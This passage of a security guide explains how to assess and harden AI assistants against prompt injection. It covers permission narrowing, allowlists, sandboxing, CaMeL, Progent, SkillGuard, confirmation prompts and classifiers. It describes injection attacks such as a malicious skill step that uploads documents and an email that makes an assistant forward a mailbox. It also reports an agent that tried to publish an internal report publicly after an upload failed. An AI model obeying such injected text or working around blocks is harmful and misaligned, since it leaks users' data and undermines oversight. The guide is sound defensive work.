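| Infrastructure | An inference server without a login | A recognisable response or version number | Fixed rules |
| Tools and skills | A tool server that puts unchecked text into a command | An understanding of the code | Review by a model that can read the code |
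| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its system instructions | What the agent does while running | A series of test conversations |
| Model | A model that accepts disguised harmful requests | A success rate over many attempts | A large set of attacks |

Yang and colleagues recommend using the test that needs the fewest resources to produce the required evidence. A fixed rule can identify an outdated server in seconds, faster and more consistently than a model, but it can't show how an agent will respond to a long conversation.

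For infrastructure, the researchers' scanner has 107 rules for identifying 75 AI products and 1,443 rules for known vulnerabilities. They say these counts show the scanner's scope, not how well it works. Of the vulnerability rules, 87 raise a warning for any version of the product. When the scanner can't determine a version, it reports every flaw in its rules for that product, so some warnings will be false. It also treats the label `latest` as newer than any numbered version, so it could miss a flaw in an old installation that still carries that label. An assessor should confirm the installed version on the server.

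The assessor should also try to connect to each server from outside the organisation's network, and then from an ordinary employee's computer. The server, its administration page and any address that lists models or settings should be unreachable or require a login. If only programs on the same machine need an inference server, it should accept connections only from that machine.

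## Reducing the attack surface and deciding whether to approve

By now the assessor has an inventory, a capability table and a list of failed tests. Some failures, such as a missing check on who sent a command, have an obvious fix. The rest come from functions that work as designed, and the team has to decide which to keep and how to contain them. The team should start with measures that still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions, and leave until last the measures that depend on a model's judgement.

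### Removing features and narrowing permissions

Removing a function stops every attack that goes through it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Users lose what the function did for them, so developers should first remove functions that few people use. The measure fails if the removal is incomplete, such as when a developer takes a tool off the model's list but leaves the server answering calls to it, or removes a "delete file" tool from an agent that can still delete files through a shell. The assessor should call the old function directly and confirm that it no longer works.

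Narrowing a permission, for example to read-only access, keeps the function but limits what it can reach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents, and 98.1% said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions. Narrowing fails when a service's permissions are broader than the task. Gmail's permission for creating drafts, for example, also allows sending. Read-only access also doesn't keep data secret, since the agent may use another tool to leak what it has read.

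*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) recommends giving each agent a narrow job. The advice is based on a year of running a browser agent at FillApp, the company Vardanyan founded. One type of agent can read and summarise pages but has no tools for clicking, typing or opening tabs. A research agent can search approved sites but can't press buttons for sending, posting or deleting. A data-entry agent fills in forms in a single tab. The host can also remove private data before the model receives a page. For example, if a recruiting agent needs LinkedIn profiles but not messages, the host can delete the inbox from the page text so that the model can't leak the messages.

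In this design, ordinary code blocks clicks on anything whose label contains words such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer", unless the user confirms. The block works regardless of what the model has read, but only if the label is accurate. Vardanyan notes that even well-known sites have buttons without labels, and a list of English words would miss a German delete button. The paper reports that the agent completed 45 of 53 benchmark challenges. Its practitioner's argument for the restrictions is sound, but it does not report how many attacks they stopped or how much legitimate work they prevented.

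### Closing the ways out

The team breaks the lethal trifecta by removing an assistant's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content or its ability to send data out. A research agent can do without private data if it runs in a browser profile with no logins. Removing untrusted content is harder, because mail, web pages and shared documents all contain it. An assistant that has to read mail needs both private data and untrusted content, so the team has to remove its ability to send data out. The assistant then can't do tasks that require all three, such as finding an invoice in the mailbox and sending the supplier a question about it. Splitting the work between two assistants helps only if they don't share notes or memory.

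A *domain allowlist* restricts outgoing connections to approved addresses. Vardanyan's example is an agent that updates Salesforce from another customer database and can reach only those two services. An injected instruction then can't make the agent send the data to an attacker's server. Someone has to maintain the list, and users will find sites missing from it. The larger weakness is that an approved site may let strangers receive data through a comment, a form or a public file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload an internal report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which many development teams would have on their allowlist.

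Isolation limits the damage a compromised process can do to the rest of the machine. For example, a tool server can run in a container that holds one folder and no credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. It often fails because a developer gives the container the whole home folder or an access token for convenience. Isolation also doesn't protect a mailbox on a remote server if the process has a token for it.

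### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

When an assistant has to read untrusted text and use powerful tools, its developer can keep the two apart inside the application. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Anna the time of tomorrow's meeting. A planning model receives only this request and writes the steps: find the meeting, extract the start time and send it to Anna. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invitation and returns the time. Ordinary code then passes that value to the mail function. An instruction hidden in the invitation may make the second model return the wrong time, but it can't add a recipient.

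*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) groups this design with others that constrain an agent's tool calls. One of them, CaMeL, also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call. CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kinds it covers, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as much input text. Developers have to rewrite an existing agent to use it.

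Progent is easier to add. It leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a set of rules, which a model writes from the user's request and may update during the task. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar defences, tested Progent with a small open-weight model:

| Task area | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
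|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0%, 1.9% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3%, 10.8% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Office work, such as mail and calendars | 0%, 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

In banking, Progent stopped nine in ten attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In office work, it halved the number of completed tasks, although no attack had succeeded there without Progent either. The agent also made about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The same small model wrote the rules, and a stronger one might write rules that block less legitimate work. A buyer should therefore measure usefulness on the tasks its own staff do.

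The researchers also tried to trick the model that writes the rules by presenting the harmful action as already authorised. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They acknowledge that the lower rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it tested defences against injections that a model repeatedly rewrote, using only the number of successes as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the ten defences stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but the rewritten attacks got past every one of the five except Progent.

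These designs work less well when the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. A planner can't work out the steps from a request like "Do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named the action. A developer can reduce this risk by offering specific actions, such as "add this meeting to my calendar".

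Some attacks work without any forbidden action. A poisoned document can still lead to a false summary, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways data can leak indirectly through their system. Saved notes can also carry an injection into a later task. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by completing the plan before any tool runs and keeping the labels on stored data from one request to the next. The paper acknowledges that strong enforcement makes the system somewhat less useful.

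### Enforcing permissions for skills

A skill's `allowed-tools` field doesn't restrict what the skill can do. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing restrictions through a manifest that lists each capability the skill needs and whether the host should allow it, ask the user or refuse. Before each tool call, SkillGuard identifies which capability the call uses and checks it against the manifest. For shell commands, a model first reads the command and any scripts it runs, so checking them still depends on a model's judgement.

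In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that uploaded the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked it because the manifest didn't include sending data to the web.

The researchers tested 50 skills, each with a disguised injection and an obvious one, in three agents. The figures show results without and with SkillGuard:

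| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% | 92.9%, 92.9% |
| Codex CLI | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% | 97.6%, 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% | 70.7%, 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3%, 20.7% | 36.7%, 18.0% | 87.1%, 80.6% |

SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Runs took 92% longer on Codex CLI, which tended to replan after a block, and 43% less time on Claude Code, which tended to stop.

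Many of the remaining attacks used permissions the skill legitimately had. In one, the attacker told a mail skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", which takes the same permissions as sending an ordinary message. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting the network addresses a skill can contact. That wouldn't stop a mail service from delivering to an attacker, but limiting the recipients would.

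The test also assumed an honest manifest. The researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill and then ran the infected version. In a marketplace, the skill's author would write the manifest, and an attacker would declare the permission to upload. An organisation that uses this kind of system should write or check the manifests itself.

Pan and colleagues set up their test to approve every declared permission that required confirmation. They argue that real users would stop more attacks by refusing suspicious requests. How much this would help depends on whether people read the requests.

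### Asking the user to confirm

Users often fail to refuse dangerous actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

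Anthropic published the study to support its decision to stop asking by default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Other evidence shows people approving out of habit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

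There is still a good case for confirmations. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. When a model handled routine actions and asked about the rest, people blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

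The two studies' results probably differ so much because participants saw different things. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad shell command among many routine ones. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to review well when requests are few, readable and about something they have an opinion on.

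A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan assigned some of the third group without randomisation, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. An organisation can set "never" itself for whatever the assistant doesn't need, which also leaves users with fewer questions.

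The remaining prompts should each cover one action, as LayerX recommended for Claude's browser extension. They should also show the full text of any message and whether the user can undo the action. SkillGuard's prompt lets the user approve similar actions for the rest of the session, within the original limits on files and addresses. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also recommend letting the user refuse either one action or the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't try the same thing another way.

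### Filtering with classifiers and warnings

A classifier is a model that flags dangerous text or actions and blocks them. It interrupts people less than confirmations do, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past it. In Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter for injected text, stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues cite OWASP's warning that a model used as a filter is itself vulnerable to injection.

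Claude Code's auto mode reduces this problem by giving its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. If a file tells the agent to upload a password, the classifier receives the upload request but not the file's instruction, and checks whether the user asked for the upload. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

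In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for example by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

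The classifier later blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, is less informative. None of its 720 injection attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop.

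Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who approves everything, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who reads each request carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. An organisation can let the classifier handle routine actions and keep confirmations for the few irreversible ones. It should also set the mode itself, because an approval step that an assessor tested in July 2026 may no longer appear. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

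Tool servers can also carry written warnings to the model. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 1,856 tools and found that only 7% had descriptions with any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, rewrites a tool's description to name its dangerous capability, the risky inputs and the requests the model should refuse. It can also ask the model to reconsider a call before making it. The researchers tested GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts based on real flaws in tool servers:

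| Tool description | Attack success | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as a warning about the right one. This suggests that specific warnings make the model more reluctant to use the tool in general, which could also affect legitimate requests, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure how many of those the model refused. The warnings also don't stop someone who calls the server without going through a model.

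Warnings are still useful until a server is repaired. The repairs in the study changed 204 lines of code on average and took 37 days, and 4 of 41 left the flaw exploitable. Someone who uses a faulty server but can't change its code can add a warning the same day, then remove the tool if the server isn't repaired.

### The mail-and-web assistant after the changes

The hypothetical assistant scored 19 when the assessor divided the harm each function could do by the effort of reaching it. Suppose its developer now makes these changes:

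| Function | Change | Old ratio | New ratio | Reason for the new ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read pages | Only the open page, when the user asks | 3 | 1 (2 / 2) | One page at a time, and the attacker needs the user to open it and ask |
| Read mail | None | 4 | 4 (4 / 1) | Anyone can still send a message |
| Send mail | Write drafts instead | 4 | 1 (1 / 1) | Injected text can shape a draft but not send it |
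| Messages from other extensions | Removed | 2 | 0 | Nothing left to call |
| Notes tool | One file, no shell | 5 | 1 (1 / 1) | An attacker can spoil the notes but not run commands |
| Settings behind login | None | 1 | 1 (4 / 4) | The attacker still needs the user's login |
| **Total** | | **19** | **8** | |

Mail reading now accounts for half the score. Users lose automatic sending and the shell, and they have to click before the assistant reads a page. These restrictions are a minor inconvenience for most office work.

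If the team lets the assistant keep sending email, the total still falls from 19 to 11, but a stranger's email could again lead the assistant to send out the contents of the mailbox. The decision to approve should therefore depend on whether data can get out, not on the total.

Removing the send function doesn't prove that the leak is closed. The assessor should check for other ways out:

- **Images and links in answers.** If the side panel loads an image from an address the model wrote, the request can carry private data in that address. The panel should show plain text or load images only from approved sites. Link previews need the same limit.
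- **The mail permission.** If the assistant saves drafts through Gmail, its token can still send them. It is safer to show the draft in the panel for the user to copy, so that the token can be read-only.
- **The draft itself.** A user may send a draft without reading it to the end. The panel should show hidden text and every recipient, including blind copies.
- **The notes file.** A shared or synchronised folder can pass the notes to other people.
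- **Analytics and logs.** Some assistants have sent users' questions to tracking companies word for word.
- **The model provider.** It receives whatever the assistant reads, so this route stays open by design and someone has to accept it.

The assessor can then repeat the mailbox injection test with a marker that asks for private data in an image address.

If the business needs the assistant to send email, the application can limit recipients to the organisation's own addresses. Limiting them to people already in the conversation would not be enough, because the attacker who wrote the email is one of them. For outside recipients, the user should confirm each message in the assistant's own panel. This reduces the risk, but data can still leak if the user approves a message without checking it carefully, so the record should list it as an open risk.

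### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU, including browser extensions and desktop clients. It also covers a server the manufacturer provides if the product can't work without it. A website or online service that isn't part of such a product generally falls under other laws. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, so an organisation that only uses an assistant has few under this law. It has more if it sells a plugin or puts its name on someone else's.

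The dates below are from the regulation as adopted in 2024, and a manufacturer should check for later amendments. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting rules also apply to older products.

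Most other duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the attack surface, list at least the main software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It isn't clear how the rule on known vulnerabilities will apply to prompt injection, which no vendor can fully fix. The law largely doesn't cover volunteers who publish skills or tool servers without a commercial purpose, so a buyer can't assume that anyone has to fix flaws in that software.

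OWASP's guidance is voluntary. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. The list also includes "excessive agency", which OWASP divides into too many functions, too broad permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. In one example, which closely resembles the hypothetical assistant, a mail summariser uses a plugin that can also send mail. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read mail, granting read-only access, or having the user review and send each message. OWASP also publishes a list for agents.

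The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary *Generative AI Profile*, NIST AI 600-1, in 2024. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection, supplier risks, monitoring and plans for switching a system off. NIST has since been drafting security controls for AI agents, so an assessor should check which version is current. Neither OWASP nor NIST certifies products through this guidance. If a vendor says its product "follows NIST", the assessor should ask which recommendations the vendor has applied and how it tested them.

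### The approval record

The decision should end in a short document that someone else can act on a year later. For the revised assistant, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the approval covers | This version of the extension and notes server, the named model, these settings, and the office staff who may use it |
| What blocks release | Test data reaches an undocumented address; another extension can start a task; the assistant can send mail; the notes tool can open a second file; a serious flaw that strangers can reach has no fix |
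| Accepted risk: false summaries | The head of the office accepts that a hostile email may distort a summary; staff check the original before making payments or signing contracts |
| Accepted risk: the provider receives mail | The person responsible for the organisation's data accepts this after reading the provider's contract |
| When to reassess | A new function, permission, destination or model; a change in the default approval mode; another plugin on the same assistant; a published attack on the product; a new owner; in any case after six months |
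| Monitoring | A log of tool calls, an alert for any new destination, and a weekly run of the regression test |
| How to revoke access | Security staff remove the extension through browser management, cancel its mail token and provider key, and stop the notes server |

The team should agree on testable blocking conditions before the final results arrive. A condition such as "acceptable security" is open to argument when the launch date is close. If a test fails, the team should fix the product or remove the function, then repeat the test. Adding a classifier and recording the failure as "mitigated" isn't enough when the same email could succeed with different wording.

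The person who accepts a risk should be responsible for what could go wrong and have the authority to say no. For example, a project manager who needs the application to launch shouldn't be the one who accepts a risk to everyone's mail. Each acceptance should record who accepted the risk, why, and when the acceptance expires, because people change jobs and the record may remain after those who understood it have left.

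Monitoring creates another store of private data. Logs of tool calls may contain mail text and access tokens, as LiteLLM's did, so the organisation should remove credentials from the logs, limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule. Someone also has to look at the alerts, because a log that nobody reads can help explain a leak afterwards but won't stop it.

The team should rehearse the revocation before release and time it. Removing the extension from the browser may leave its mail token valid on the developer's server, so the team should finish by trying to read the test mailbox with the old token. If the token still works, the organisation can't yet cut off the assistant's access, and the assistant isn't ready for release.
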